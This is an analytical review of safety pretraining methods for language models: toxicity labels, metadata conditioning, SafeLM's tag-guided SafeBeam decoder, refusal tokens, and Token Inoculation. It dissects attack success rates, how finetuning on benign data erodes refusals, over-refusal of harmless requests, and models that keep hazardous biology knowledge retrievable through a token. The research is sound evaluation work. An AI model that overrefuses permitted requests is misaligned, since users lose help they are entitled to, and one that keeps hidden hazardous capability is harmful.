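Korbak and colleagues published no score for prompts without a control token, but Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) did for a similar method. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, they added toxicity labels to the pretraining text of models with 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters. These models were 50% to 70% less likely than standard models to produce a toxic continuation when the prompt included a label, but only 5% to 13% less likely when it didn't.

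### How much of the toxicity gain needs the label

The labels in this experiment were ordinary words, not reserved tokens. In one version, toxic text began with "toxicity: 0.5" and mild text with "toxicity: 0.1". In the other, the label was a short phrase such as "This is a non-toxic post". Prabhumoye and colleagues cut the corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They labelled 90% of samples scoring 0.5 or more. Of those scoring below 0.1, they labelled half in the number version and 90% in the phrase version, and they left the samples in between unlabelled.

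About 79% of training samples in the number version and 65% in the phrase version therefore had no label, so a prompt without a label has the same format as most of the text these models were trained on. Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, left only 1% of sentences unmarked.

The test followed Gehman and colleagues' procedure, with 25 short continuations for each of about 100,000 of their text openings. The toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one continuation was toxic, again according to Perspective API. These are the results for the phrase version, with models trained on 150 million samples:

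| Parameters | Standard | Filtered | Trained with labels, none in the prompt | Trained with labels, "non-toxic" label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

This is enough to split the gain into the two parts from the previous section. For the largest model, the total drop is 0.24, of which 0.05, or about a fifth, remains without the label. For the smallest model, less than a tenth remains. The highest remaining share among the main models was 27%, for a small model with the number label. The paper's headline figure, a 61% reduction in toxicity probability, is an average over four models given the label. Without the label, the same average is about 8%.

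The label-free reduction in the table grows with model size, from 5% to 9% to 13%. Larger models would benefit more if this trend holds, but it is based on only three model sizes, with one score for each.

### Does this contradict the zero-gain prediction?

The mixture identity predicts no gain if the model can write the labels itself, or if the unlabelled training text is a random sample of the whole. Neither holds here. Labels occur only at the very start of a training sample, so a model continuing a prompt is already past the point where it might write one. And the unlabelled samples are far from random. In the phrase version, the share of them that scored 0.5 or more was

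0.1 × 4.14% / 65.14% ≈ 0.64%

compared with 4.14% in the corpus as a whole. A missing label is therefore evidence that the text is harmless, much like a missing harmfulness tag. It cuts the odds of a toxic sample to about 15% of what they were. If a prompt's wording alone gave it a 50% chance of coming from a toxic sample, the missing label should bring that down to about 13%.

The labelling also removed most of the mildest text from the unlabelled pool. Samples scoring below 0.1 make up 34.6% of the corpus but only 5.3% of the unlabelled samples in the phrase version, which might make unlabelled output somewhat harsher. In the number version, they make up about 22% of the unlabelled samples. This difference could explain why, without a label, the small models' toxicity probability fell more in the number version (by 13% and 11%) than in the phrase version (by 7% and 5%). At 1.3 billion parameters,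 the two versions were about equal.

So the small gain without a label doesn't refute the theory, because it may come entirely from the choice of which samples to leave unlabelled. Testing this would require training a model on text with labels removed at random at every level of toxicity, often enough to make the unlabelled format familiar. If that model were still less toxic than a standard one when prompted without a label, the labels themselves would have changed how it writes plain text.

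### Filtering, and what tuning for the label costs

For the filtered models, Prabhumoye and colleagues simply replaced the 4.14% of samples that scored 0.5 or more with non-toxic ones. Toxicity probability fell by 16% to 20%, more than in any of the main labelled models when tested without the label. With a stricter cut-off of 0.35, the reduction reached 37% in a model with 357 million parameters. A developer who releases weights and can't make people use the label would get more from the filter, at least on this measure.

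The same paper contains a hint that tuning a model for use with its label can make it slightly worse without one. In the phrase version, the share of mild samples with a label was 11%, 50% or 90%. Averaging the published results for the four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters gives these reductions in toxicity probability:

| Share of mild samples labelled | With the label | Without the label |
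|---|---|---|
| 11% | 44% | 10% |
| 50% | 56% | 10% |
| 90% | 61% | 8% |

Anyone choosing by the score with the label would pick 90%, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did for their main models. The scores in the right-hand column barely change, and individual models don't all follow the same order, so the apparent worsening may be noise. But the improvement in the middle column clearly doesn't carry over to unlabelled prompts.

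Even the gain with the label varies between tests. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried both labelling methods again on a one-billion-parameter model and supplied the non-toxic label at test time. On ToxiGen, a collection of prompts about demographic groups, the toxicity score fell from 41 out of 100 for standard pretraining to 22 with the number and 19 with the phrase. On a sample of Gehman and colleagues' prompts, it fell only from 31 to 28 with the number and 30 with the phrase. This second result makes the 61% look less dependable, though it isn't a failed replication, because the two papers used different training data and summarized the scores differently.

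The main experiment of Li and colleagues used no labels. They trained models on a cleaned web corpus and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. When 4chan supplied 10% of the data, the toxicity score on Gehman and colleagues' prompts rose from 31 to 46. When they put a plain-language instruction to be respectful before each prompt, that model's score dropped to 25, while the score of the model trained only on clean text stayed at 31.

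The ranking of the two models therefore reverses when the instruction is removed. Li and colleagues attribute the better steering to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, and simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately when they used activations from the model trained with 4chan data. That supports the usual argument for labelling toxic text instead of deleting it. But a model that needs to have seen toxic text to avoid it may write more of it whenever the steering is missing.

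### Leaving the label out at the end of training

Another approach is to get the model used to plain text before anyone uses it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) do this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* with a method called MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"). For the first 90% of training, every document begins with metadata, in this case the web domain it came from, such as en.wikipedia.org. For the last 10%, the cooldown, documents have no domain attached. The cooldown continues the same learning-rate schedule and uses documents the model hasn't seen yet. The training objective excludes the domains, so the model learns to use them but not to write them.

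Gao and colleagues showed why the last phase matters by training a 1.6-billion-parameter model with addresses all the way through. Tested without an address, it averaged 50.3 on ten question-answering and reasoning tasks, against 55.7 for standard pretraining. On one set of difficult science questions, it scored 28.8, against 42.7. MeCo averaged 56.7 on the ten tasks. Mixing in 10% plain documents throughout training worked almost as well, at 56.4, so most of the improvement comes from having enough plain text somewhere in training. Only 1% of the sentences in Korbak and colleagues' data were unmarked, which seems low by comparison, and their model may well be less capable without its token than with it.

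Gao and colleagues measured toxicity with Korbak and colleagues' procedure, including the 4,096 samples and the Detoxify classifier. But they sampled from the standard model and MeCo, each both with en.wikipedia.org at the start and with only the usual start marker. This design can separate the effects that the 2023 experiment mixed.

The Wikipedia address lowered average toxicity in both models. The standard model had never had addresses in front of its training documents, yet it still produced milder text after one, presumably because web pages mention Wikipedia and other sites all the time. Some of the improvement that MeCo gets from the prefix would therefore have happened without any special training. The part that MeCo's training adds is

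(MeCo without prefix − MeCo with prefix) − (standard without prefix − standard with prefix)

Gao and colleagues report that the prefix worked better on MeCo, so this quantity is positive. They describe the reduction in toxicity from the prefix as several-fold and claim no reduction for MeCo without it. The theory predicts no reduction without the prefix, because the cooldown trains the model on ordinary documents with no address, and a model that fit those documents perfectly would be as toxic as ordinary web text.

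A Wikipedia address is also an odd safety label because it prompts the model to write an encyclopedia article. Such articles are usually polite, but few users want every answer in that form. The "good" token used by Korbak and colleagues doesn't restrict the genre, at least in principle.

Applying a cooldown to safety labels would involve a trade-off that doesn't arise with web addresses. Suppose a model is trained with a harmfulness tag, 10% of texts are flagged, and a long run of untagged tokens suggests that a text is safe. If the last phase of training uses the same mix of texts without tags, flagged texts look the same as the others, so the probability of harm in that phase stays at 10% however long the untagged run gets. The cooldown would make plain prompts more familiar but, in theory, remove the safety benefit of leaving the tag out. Removing flagged texts from the last phase would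 avoid this, but part of the safety gain would then come from filtering, so the evaluation would need a comparison model trained on filtered data.

### Capability survives without the label better than safety does

Several of these papers also measured general capability, where label-free models do better. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared kinds of metadata on models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They put the metadata between two special markers in front of 90% of the documents and left the markers empty for the rest. The table gives average accuracy with five solved examples in the prompt. The tasks differ between the two papers, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

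| Metadata | Standard | Trained with metadata, none in the prompt | Trained with metadata, suitable metadata in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web domain, then cooldown (Gao and colleagues) | 55.7 | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| Full web address (Fan and colleagues) | 46.7 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Topic and format (Fan and colleagues) | 46.7 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Quality score (Fan and colleagues) | 46.7 | 46.6 | 47.0 |

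A model pretrained with web addresses keeps about two thirds of its capability gain when the prompt has no address. In the experiments of Prabhumoye and colleagues, models in most cases kept between a tenth and a quarter of their toxicity reduction without the token. This difference makes sense if addresses mainly speed up learning. Fan and colleagues' address-trained model needed 60 billion tokens to match the accuracy that the standard model reached after 100 billion. The prediction of zero gain without a token assumes that both models have already learned everything the data can teach, and neither of these had. But a model that learns web text faster also learns the insults in it faster, so a capability gain on plain prompts is no reason to expect a safety gain on them.

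The capability gain isn't well established either. Gao and colleagues found gains on three corpora and at four model sizes, though only 0.2 points at 600 million parameters. They estimated the noise in the average at 0.1 points, but from runs that shared the first 90% of training, so the noise between separate runs is probably larger. Fan and colleagues trained a model by the MeCo recipe, and it scored 46.7 with five examples, the same as the standard model. They suggest differences in data, models and evaluation software as possible reasons why they found no gain.

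The quality score is the label in the table most similar to a safety label. A classifier assigns it to each document on a scale from 0 to 5, the same range as SafeLM's safety scale. Training with quality scores brought no benefit when the prompt omitted them, and with no solved examples in the prompt, the model averaged 45.8, nearly a point below the standard model. Combining quality scores with web addresses also cancelled the gain from the addresses. These tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so they can't settle whether a safety label would have the same effect, but they make it risky to cite the success of web addresses as evidence for labels that a classifier assigns.

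In the "no metadata" tests, Fan and colleagues still put the two empty markers in front of every prompt, in effect marking the metadata as missing. All the training text for those models had the markers. Someone who downloads the weights and types a question without the markers would be using a format that never occurred in training, and the table has no score for that format.

### Short prompts

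Fan and colleagues' web-address model gained 1.1 points with five examples in the prompt but only 0.2 with none. In Higuchi and colleagues' artificial languages, models trained with labels likewise did badly on short unlabelled prompts and recovered on longer ones. To find the cause, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify from the networks' activations which grammar had produced a string. After five symbols, the classifiers were at about chance level for models trained with three or five labels, and clearly better for the model trained without any. After 50 to 100 symbols, most of this gap had disappeared.

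If safety labels have the same effect, a label-trained model might need more text to detect that a short prompt is the start of something abusive. This could make its output more or less toxic, since a model that doesn't detect abuse may neither avoid it nor continue it. None of the toxicity tests above varied prompt length, though doing so would take little work.

There is some evidence that recognition holds up on longer prompts. Prabhumoye and colleagues gave their models 32 examples of posts judged offensive or inoffensive, or judged in similar ways, without adding a toxicity label, and asked them to judge a new post. At 8.3 billion parameters, the average score rose from 54.7 for standard pretraining to 61.7 for the labelled model, where guessing would score 50. However, the filtered model reached 61.0, so the labels explain little of the gain. Despite its better recognition, the labelled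 model's chance of writing something toxic on a plain prompt fell by only 13%.

### Labels don't demonstrate the behaviour that developers want

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* makes a more basic criticism of tagging, and of removing or rewriting harmful text. It argues that these methods change the model's predictions about text but never show it how the finished assistant should behave, so that behavior still has to come from later training on conversations. The paper instead inserts short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In these comments, an assistant reflects on what it has just read, using a written list of values.

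The criticism applies well to the "good" and "bad" tokens. A "good" token in front of a gardening tip marks the tip as mild but doesn't teach the model how to answer a request for a bomb recipe. The criticism applies less well to SafeLM, whose pretraining data also included refusals, which are direct examples of an assistant declining a request. The main experiments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compare the method with standard and filtered pretraining but not with a tagged model, so they don't show whether the comments work better than tags.

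The method also uses a special token, an assistant marker that comes before every inserted comment and before the assistant's replies in later training and in use. Ordinary chat software adds the marker automatically, so it is less likely to be missing in a chat product, but not when someone runs the base model on plain text. The marker alone isn't sufficient. The benefits shrank when the later training data didn't match the persona in the comments, even though the marker was still there.

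## What is measured when the decoder uses the token?

A control token can change a model's output without appearing in the prompt. For example, SafeBeam, the decoder built for SafeLM, checks at every step how likely the model is to write the harmfulness tag next. Maini and colleagues report that the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Only about half of that reduction remains when the decoder does not use the tag.

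### How SafeBeam chooses text

Ordinary sampling picks one token at random at each step and can't take it back. Beam search keeps several partial texts, called beams, in play at once. It extends each beam with several possible next tokens, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each extended text, and keeps the k texts with the highest totals. SafeBeam adds a filter to this procedure. Each step goes as follows:

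1. Extend each of the k beams with its N likeliest next tokens.
2. Run the model on every extended text and read off the probability that the tag comes next.
3. Drop the half of the extended texts with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the remaining half, keep the k texts with the highest total log-probability.

Take an invented prompt, "The caller kept shouting, so I told him", with one beam and four candidates for the next word:

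| Next word | Probability | Tag probability after it | Implied chance of flagged text | What SafeBeam does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to | 0.40 | 0.030 | 60% | Drops it |
| I | 0.25 | 0.045 | 90% | Drops it |
| that | 0.20 | 0.012 | 24% | Keeps it |
| politely | 0.05 | 0.004 | 8% | Passes it through the filter, then rejects it as less likely than "that" |

Plain beam search would have chosen "to", but SafeBeam chooses "that". It doesn't choose "politely", which has a lower tag probability, because it uses the tag probability only to decide which half of the candidates to drop.

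The fourth column follows from the 5% tag rate in flagged text and the absence of tags elsewhere. In a perfectly fitted model,

P(tag next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × P(flagged | text so far)

A tag probability of 0.030 means a 60% chance that the text is of the flagged kind. Values much above 0.05 shouldn't occur, at least in the base model.

SafeBeam's filter is cruder than conditioning the model on a safe label. Conditioning would multiply each word's probability by the chance that the text is safe. In the example, this gives 0.16 for "to" and 0.152 for "that", so "to" would still be slightly ahead, whereas SafeBeam removes it.

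The filter also compares candidates only with one another, so it keeps two of the four however high or low their tag probabilities are. If all four were near 0.045, the text would continue in a harmful direction. If all four were close to zero, as in a recipe or an arithmetic problem, the differences between them would be mostly noise, and with a single beam the filter would discard the most likely next word about half the time. More beams should reduce this problem, because the search keeps several similar versions of the text, but it is still a reason to test SafeBeam on ordinary tasks as well as harmful ones.

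SafeBeam also takes more compute than plain beam search. With ten beams and ten candidates per beam, it runs the model on a hundred texts per step, while plain beam search with ten beams runs it on ten.

### Which scores use SafeBeam

Maini and colleagues tested their models at three stages. They gave the base models openings of harmful texts to complete. They then instruction-tuned the models on conversations that included refusals and tested them on harmful requests from four standard collections. Finally, they finetuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and repeated the tests on harmful requests. The mathematics contains nothing harmful, but such training often wears away refusals that a model learned late. The ASRs were:

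| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining, without SafeBeam | Safety pretraining, with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign finetuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The two headline numbers come from opposite ends of the bottom row. The abstract gives 8.4% and the body of the paper gives 8.3%, presumably because of rounding. The abstract of the version Maini and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gives the same two numbers. It lists steering with the tag as one of the method's four steps, but the sentence reporting the result attributes the fall to "safety-pretrained models" and doesn't mention SafeBeam or the finetuning on mathematics.

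Of the total fall of 30.5 percentage points, 15.8 appear without SafeBeam and the other 14.7 only with it. The figure for a safety-pretrained model run in ordinary software would therefore probably be nearer 23% than 8% on these requests after similar finetuning.

The base models show the same split. The paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 44% for the standard model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one, and calls this a fourfold difference. But the 11% was measured with SafeBeam. Without SafeBeam, the safety-pretrained model's ASR is 28.8%, and the standard model's is about 1.5 times as high. This is still a worthwhile improvement, but a much smaller one.

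The headline uses finetuned models because, after instruction tuning (the middle row), every model scores so close to zero that the tests barely distinguish them. Finetuning on mathematics then raises the standard model's ASR from 1.6% to 38.8%, a factor of 24, although the paper calls this "nearly quadrupling". The safety-pretrained models' ASR rises from 0.7% to 23.0%, or from 0.0% to 8.3% with SafeBeam, which the paper calls "only a marginal increase".

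All three columns end up not far below their base-model values. This comparison is loose because the base models had different prompts, but it suggests that the finetuning mostly removed what instruction tuning had added. If so, safety pretraining helps mainly by making the base model safer, and less by protecting later safety training from damage.

### What the training data contributes

Maini and colleagues also trained a series of models on progressively richer data and measured each one's ASR after benign finetuning:

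| Pretraining data | ASR | Change from the row above, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% | |
| Only text with a safety score of 0, the safest | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% | −2.1 |

A language model produced the rewritten text by turning risky web pages into material that supplies context. One original page offers a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, and the rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The refusals are dialogues in which an assistant declines a request inspired by a harmful page and explains why. The moral education data consists of those dialogues recast as articles.

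For the last row, the paper's chart gives 23.0%, but its discussion gives 20.0% and calls moral education the largest gain. The higher figure is probably right, because it matches the main results. With either figure, moral education adds less than the rewritten text or the refusals do.

Training on only the safest text made the result worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Prabhumoye and colleagues, however, found that filtering lowered toxicity. The two results are compatible because Prabhumoye and colleagues counted toxic continuations by a base model, while Maini and colleagues counted harmful requests that a finetuned chat model obeyed. Maini and colleagues also used a much stricter filter, which kept only text with the lowest of six scores. The five-point rise comes from comparing single models, so another pair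 of training runs might give a smaller gap.

None of the first four changes needs a token at inference, and together they account for the whole fall from 38.8% to 23.0%. Korbak and colleagues didn't report this kind of gain without the token. But the gain comes from new text, not labels, so it doesn't test the zero-gain prediction.

### Splitting the last step

The remaining fall, from 23.0% to 8.3%, can't simply be credited to SafeBeam, because the two figures probably come from different weights. The 23.0% is also the end point of the data series above, where the tag isn't mentioned. The download page for the base model, locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, also suggests that it was trained without the tag, since the released model's name lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education but no tag. The name may be incomplete, but if this model wasn't trained with the tag, it has no learned tag signal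 for SafeBeam to use.

If so, the last step mixes a change in training with a change in decoding. Let T be the ASR of the tagged model with ordinary sampling, and B its ASR with plain beam search. Then

23.0 − 8.3 = (23.0 − T) + (T − B) + (B − 8.3)

The first bracket is the effect of training with the tag, the second is the effect of switching from sampling to beam search, and the third is the effect of reading the tag. They sum to 14.7 points, but Maini and colleagues report neither T nor B, so their results don't show how much each effect contributes. With hypothetical values of 25 for T and 18 for B, the brackets would be −2, 7 and 9.7.

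The first bracket could plausibly be negative. The data series starts from text scored as safe and adds only rewritten or newly written material. The tag goes into text scored as unsafe, so tagged pretraining seems to bring raw harmful text back in. That could raise T, much as the 4chan posts raised toxicity in the experiment by Li and colleagues. But for a model that has learned the tag, an untagged prompt is mild evidence of safe text, which should lower T. I doubt anyone could reliably guess the sign of this bracket without running the test.

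One experiment in the paper isolates, or nearly isolates, the effect of when the tag is introduced in training. ASR after benign finetuning was about 8% when the tag was part of pretraining, and about 30% when the model had standard pretraining and the tag was introduced only in instruction tuning. Maini and colleagues conclude that the association between the tag and unsafe text has to form during pretraining to survive later finetuning.

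The conclusion is plausible, but the gap of 22 points overstates the support for it. Standard pretraining uses raw web data, so the 30% model also went without the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education. In the data series, those changes took ASR from 38.8% to 23.0%. Suppose they would have reduced the 30% by the same proportion:

30% × 23.0 / 38.8 ≈ 18%

That leaves about 10 points for putting the tag into pretraining. This estimate assumes that the effects multiply and that both scores were measured with SafeBeam. The 8% score almost certainly was, since it closely matches the headline score. A fair test would give both models the same rewritten text and refusals.

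Maini and colleagues also tested tag rates of 3%, 5% and 10% in flagged text, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. A higher rate should give the decoder a stronger signal, since the tag's probability in flagged text can rise to 10%, but it also interrupts the text more often.

### Beam search is a change in its own right

For ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues used top-k sampling, drawing each token from the ten most likely. They stopped after 256 tokens and averaged ASR over five samples. For SafeBeam, they kept ten beams and generated the same length. They say the setup matches the SafeLM experiments.

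When SafeBeam replaces sampling, the decoder both starts to use the tag and searches for likely text instead of sampling. Beam search often produces repetition when it continues open-ended prompts, especially with small models. The HarmBench judge does not count vague text as harmful, so repeated sentences could pass as a safe answer. Beam search could also make the output more harmful if the most likely continuation of a harmful opening is harmful and sampled text sometimes drifts off the subject.

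The missing control is a comparison of SafeBeam's ASR with that of plain beam search on the same tagged weights, with the same ten beams and the same length. A version that drops a random half of the candidates at each step would also help, by showing how much of the effect comes from disturbing the search and how much from the tag. The standard model should also be tested with beam search, since its 38.8% presumably comes from sampling.

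A decoder may be able to use the tag with much less compute by sampling normally and stopping at the first tag, which requires no beams or extra runs of the model. At the 5% tag rate, a perfectly fitted model that is clearly writing flagged text has only about an 8% chance of writing 50 tokens without a tag, and a 0.6% chance of writing 100. The rule would therefore interrupt most such answers fairly early. These percentages are a best case, because instruction tuning may well have made the tag rarer. It would be good to know how much SafeBeam improves on this simple rule before spending the extra compute.

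### The best starting time depends on the decoder

Sam and colleagues used the two decoders to study when safety data should enter pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Every model began with text scored as safe, and the rewritten text, refusals and tagged text came in after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth model, labeled 100%, trained on safe text throughout, which amounts to filtering.

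The split between decoders that the base models showed also appears at the later stages. These starting times had the lowest ASR:

| Stage | Top-k sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign finetuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |

A developer who tested only with sampling would delay the safety data, and one who tested only with SafeBeam would include it from the start. Both would be right for their own decoder. (The pattern isn't universal, since in a test with adversarial suffixes SafeBeam did best with the later starts.)

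Sam and colleagues hypothesize an explanation for each column. With sampling, a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before it trains on safety data, because the safety data then attaches to concepts that are already stable. With SafeBeam, the decoder depends on accurate tag probabilities, which should improve the longer the model trains with the tag.

The timing of the safety data is confounded with its quantity here. Starting at 0% leaves 600 billion tokens of training with the safety data in the mix, starting at 20% leaves 480 billion, and starting at 60% leaves 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that more safety data didn't consistently produce safer models. The sampling results support that reply, since the model with the most safety data wasn't the best. But in the SafeBeam column, the model that saw the most tagged text was the best at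 all three stages, which is what an effect of quantity alone would produce.

The size of the noise is also hard to judge. The reported spread for sampling covers repeated sampling from a model, and SafeBeam has no spread because it always gives the same output for the same prompt. Neither measures how much retraining the models would change the ranking. Repeats are understandably scarce, since training each model takes 32 high-end processors about a week. I'd trust the broad finding that the decoder matters more than the exact choice between 20% and 60%.

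These results come closer than the SafeLM results to separating the effects of training and decoding, because they include tagged models scored with both decoders. The comparison still lacks plain beam search, though the 100% model could help. That model never saw the tag, so its tag probabilities carry no information, and running SafeBeam on it is roughly equivalent to the control that drops candidates at random.

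### Short circuits and refusals of harmless requests

A decoder that avoids risky text may also make harmless answers less helpful. Maini and colleagues checked for this with 300 requests that sound controversial but are harmless. A language model sorted the answers into helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. The safety-pretrained model did at least as well as the standard one, and they conclude that safety pretraining doesn't seem to reduce helpfulness.

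That comparison doesn't include SafeBeam. The low ASR of 8.3% and the reassuring result on harmless requests therefore come from different decoders, and probably from different weights, so an operator can't assume that one system would achieve both.

The capability scores have the same limitation, since the table has no row for the tagged model. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% for raw data and 42.9% for the full set of rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, though both scores are too low for the drop to mean much. If SafeBeam sometimes discards the most likely next word in harmless text, as the step-by-step example suggests, I'd look for damage in long calculations.

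Sam and colleagues tested SafeBeam on harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They put answers that break off at the tag in a separate category called "shortcircuit". SafeBeam drops only the half of the candidates more likely to lead to the tag and doesn't ban the tag itself, so an answer can still break off there. In a real service, the operator could replace the broken-off answer with a standard refusal.

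A short circuit gives the user a refusal, so it is a success after a request for a bomb recipe and a failure after a request for a cake recipe. Keeping short circuits as a separate category is sensible for research, but anyone estimating what users would experience should add them to the refusals. Researchers who report ASR with SafeBeam should also state whether generation stops at the tag, because a judge will rarely find harm in an answer that ends after a few words.

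With ordinary sampling, introducing the safety data earlier made the models slightly more willing to answer Alpaca requests. With SafeBeam, introducing it earlier led to modestly more refusals, but a larger share of the compliant answers were helpful. Sam and colleagues suggest that early training makes the tag match truly unsafe text more closely, so the filter removes the right candidates more often.

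These side effects would probably be larger in a public service. Alpaca's instructions are mostly innocuous, and a filter is more likely to make mistakes on harmless questions about drugs, weapons or crime. Running SafeBeam on the 300 controversial-sounding requests from the SafeLM evaluation would test this directly.

### One token and an adjustable threshold

SafeBeam checks the tag after every candidate at every step. Refusal tokens, which Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Maini and colleagues cite as a forerunner, require only one check per answer. In the finetuning data, each answer begins with a token that marks it as a refusal or a normal response. At inference, the decoder checks the probability of the refusal token before the answer starts. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the decoder writes the refusal token and the model then refuses.

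Suppose the refusal token has a probability of 0.3 for a request. The model answers if the threshold is 0.5 and refuses if it is 0.2. The operator can change the threshold without retraining. A model can also have separate refusal tokens for different kinds of request, so a medical service could be lenient about questions on drugs and strict about questions on hacking.

This makes the trade-off between safety and helpfulness easy to measure. Testers can run the same model at a range of thresholds and plot ASR on harmful requests against refusals of harmless ones. A single pair of scores is not very informative, because another threshold would give another pair. SafeBeam has no such threshold. The share of candidates it drops could be changed, but the filter is relative, so it would still drop the same share for a cake recipe as for a bomb recipe. A version that dropped only candidates above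 a fixed tag probability would behave more like a refusal token, and might do less harm to ordinary answers.

With refusal tokens, the decision to refuse comes before the answer, so the scheme can't catch a response that starts harmless and turns harmful halfway through. SafeBeam might catch one. Refusal tokens are also added only in finetuning. The result of about 30% for a harmfulness tag added at that stage suggests that later training could weaken them, although that experiment used a different token and decoder.

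As an intermediate approach, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserts short written reflections into the pretraining text at regular intervals, so that the model learns to assess the safety of the preceding text as part of ordinary writing. In models of 1.7 billion parameters, this improved the classification of unsafe text and substantially reduced the success of inference-time and finetuning attacks. A written reflection is easier for people to check than a tag probability of 0.03. But it raises the same issue for evaluation, because the model can note that a text is unsafe and still continue it. The reflection makes the model safer only if the model or the decoder acts on it.

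## Can training make the token-free model the safe one?

Inoculation marks only the undesired training text with a token and omits that token when the model is used, the reverse of supplying a "good" token. Training ties the undesired behaviour to the token, so a plain prompt should get the model's best behaviour. The score without the token therefore becomes the main result, and the score with it becomes a check on what the model can still do. This approach has some theoretical support, since a missing harmfulness tag is itself evidence that text is safe.

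Lee and colleagues tested the idea in July 2026 with a method they call Token Inoculation. Without the token, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a test of hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. In a separate training run, the model scored 80.4% with the token.

### How Token Inoculation works

Lee and colleagues took instruction-tuned models and continued their pretraining, meaning further next-token training on documents, with 5,000 documents from a collection on hazardous biology and 10,000 general ones. Software scored each biology sentence by whether its wording was closer to laboratory work on genes and organisms or to clinical medicine. The token was placed directly before the 40.5% of biology sentences that scored above a threshold, but the models were not trained to predict the token itself.

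The marked sentences are only loosely "hazardous." In one document that Lee and colleagues print, the token comes before a textbook fact about which immune cells control a common virus.

The second stage was finetuning on multiple-choice questions. For 2,000 questions about the hazardous material, the training text had the token followed by the answer. For 500 of those questions (all 2,000 for one model), it also had a version with a refusal and no token. The training data also included about 7,000 ordinary conversations and general questions, all without the token, to preserve the model's other abilities. When a question appears with both an answer and a refusal, only the presence or absence of the token determines which one the model should produce.

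Lee and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured benign performance by averaging scores on general biology, virology and non-science subjects from MMLU, a standard exam-style test. The last column below shows this average after training, divided by the original model's average.

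| Model | WMDP-Bio, original | WMDP-Bio, trained, no token | Benign performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 79.2% | 17.9% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73.8% | 26.4% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 64.6% | 17.4% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.8% | 30.2% | 78% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 75.8% | 22.1% | 101% |

The paper's abstract gives "near 18%" and 93% for the whole range from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but only the largest Qwen model matches both numbers. Two of the five models lost more than a fifth of their benign performance.

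The effect also varies widely by subject, which can't be seen from the average. In the separate run, which used an ordinary chat format, the largest Qwen model refused 20% of the general biology questions and 25% of the virology questions, but almost none of the non-science ones. Its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 66.4% on general biology and rose from 79.4% to 89.2% on non-science subjects. The extra finetuning probably caused the rise, since non-science accuracy was just as high with the token present. A biology student using this model would have a much worse experience than you would expect from the 93%.

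### The low score measures refusals

Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so a model that knew nothing and guessed would score about 25%. A score of 17.9% is below that because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The chat-format run reports refusals separately:

| Model | Correct, no token | Refused, no token | Correct, token supplied | Correct, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 10.1% | 86.3% | 80.4% | 79.2% |
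| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17.6% | 78.1% | 70.7% | 69.8% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 9.9% | 85.0% | 72.9% | 75.8% |

Without the token, the Qwen model answered 13.7% of the questions and got most of those right:

10.1 / (100 − 86.3) ≈ 74%

The same calculation gives 80% for Llama and 66% for Phi-4, far above guessing. The models may have answered the easier questions, so these percentages could overstate what they know about the rest. But the fourth column shows that one token restores nearly the original score, so the knowledge is still in the weights.

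Methods that remove knowledge, such as data filtering and unlearning, produce a different pattern of responses. Unlearning edits the weights so the model can no longer produce the hazardous material. When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options and let the models write freely, a model trained with an unlearning method called RMU refused 0.4% of the hazardous questions and answered 91% incorrectly. The model with Token Inoculation refused 88%. Refusing looks safer here, because a wrong answer can still contain useful laboratory detail. At least one of three judge models found such detail in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers and 6.9% of the inoculated model's.

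A model can score even lower without the token and still have the knowledge. Lee and colleagues gave the model that writes free-form answers another round of refusal training. It then scored 1.3% on the hazardous questions without the token and 43.6% with it, about the same as the original model's 42.7%.

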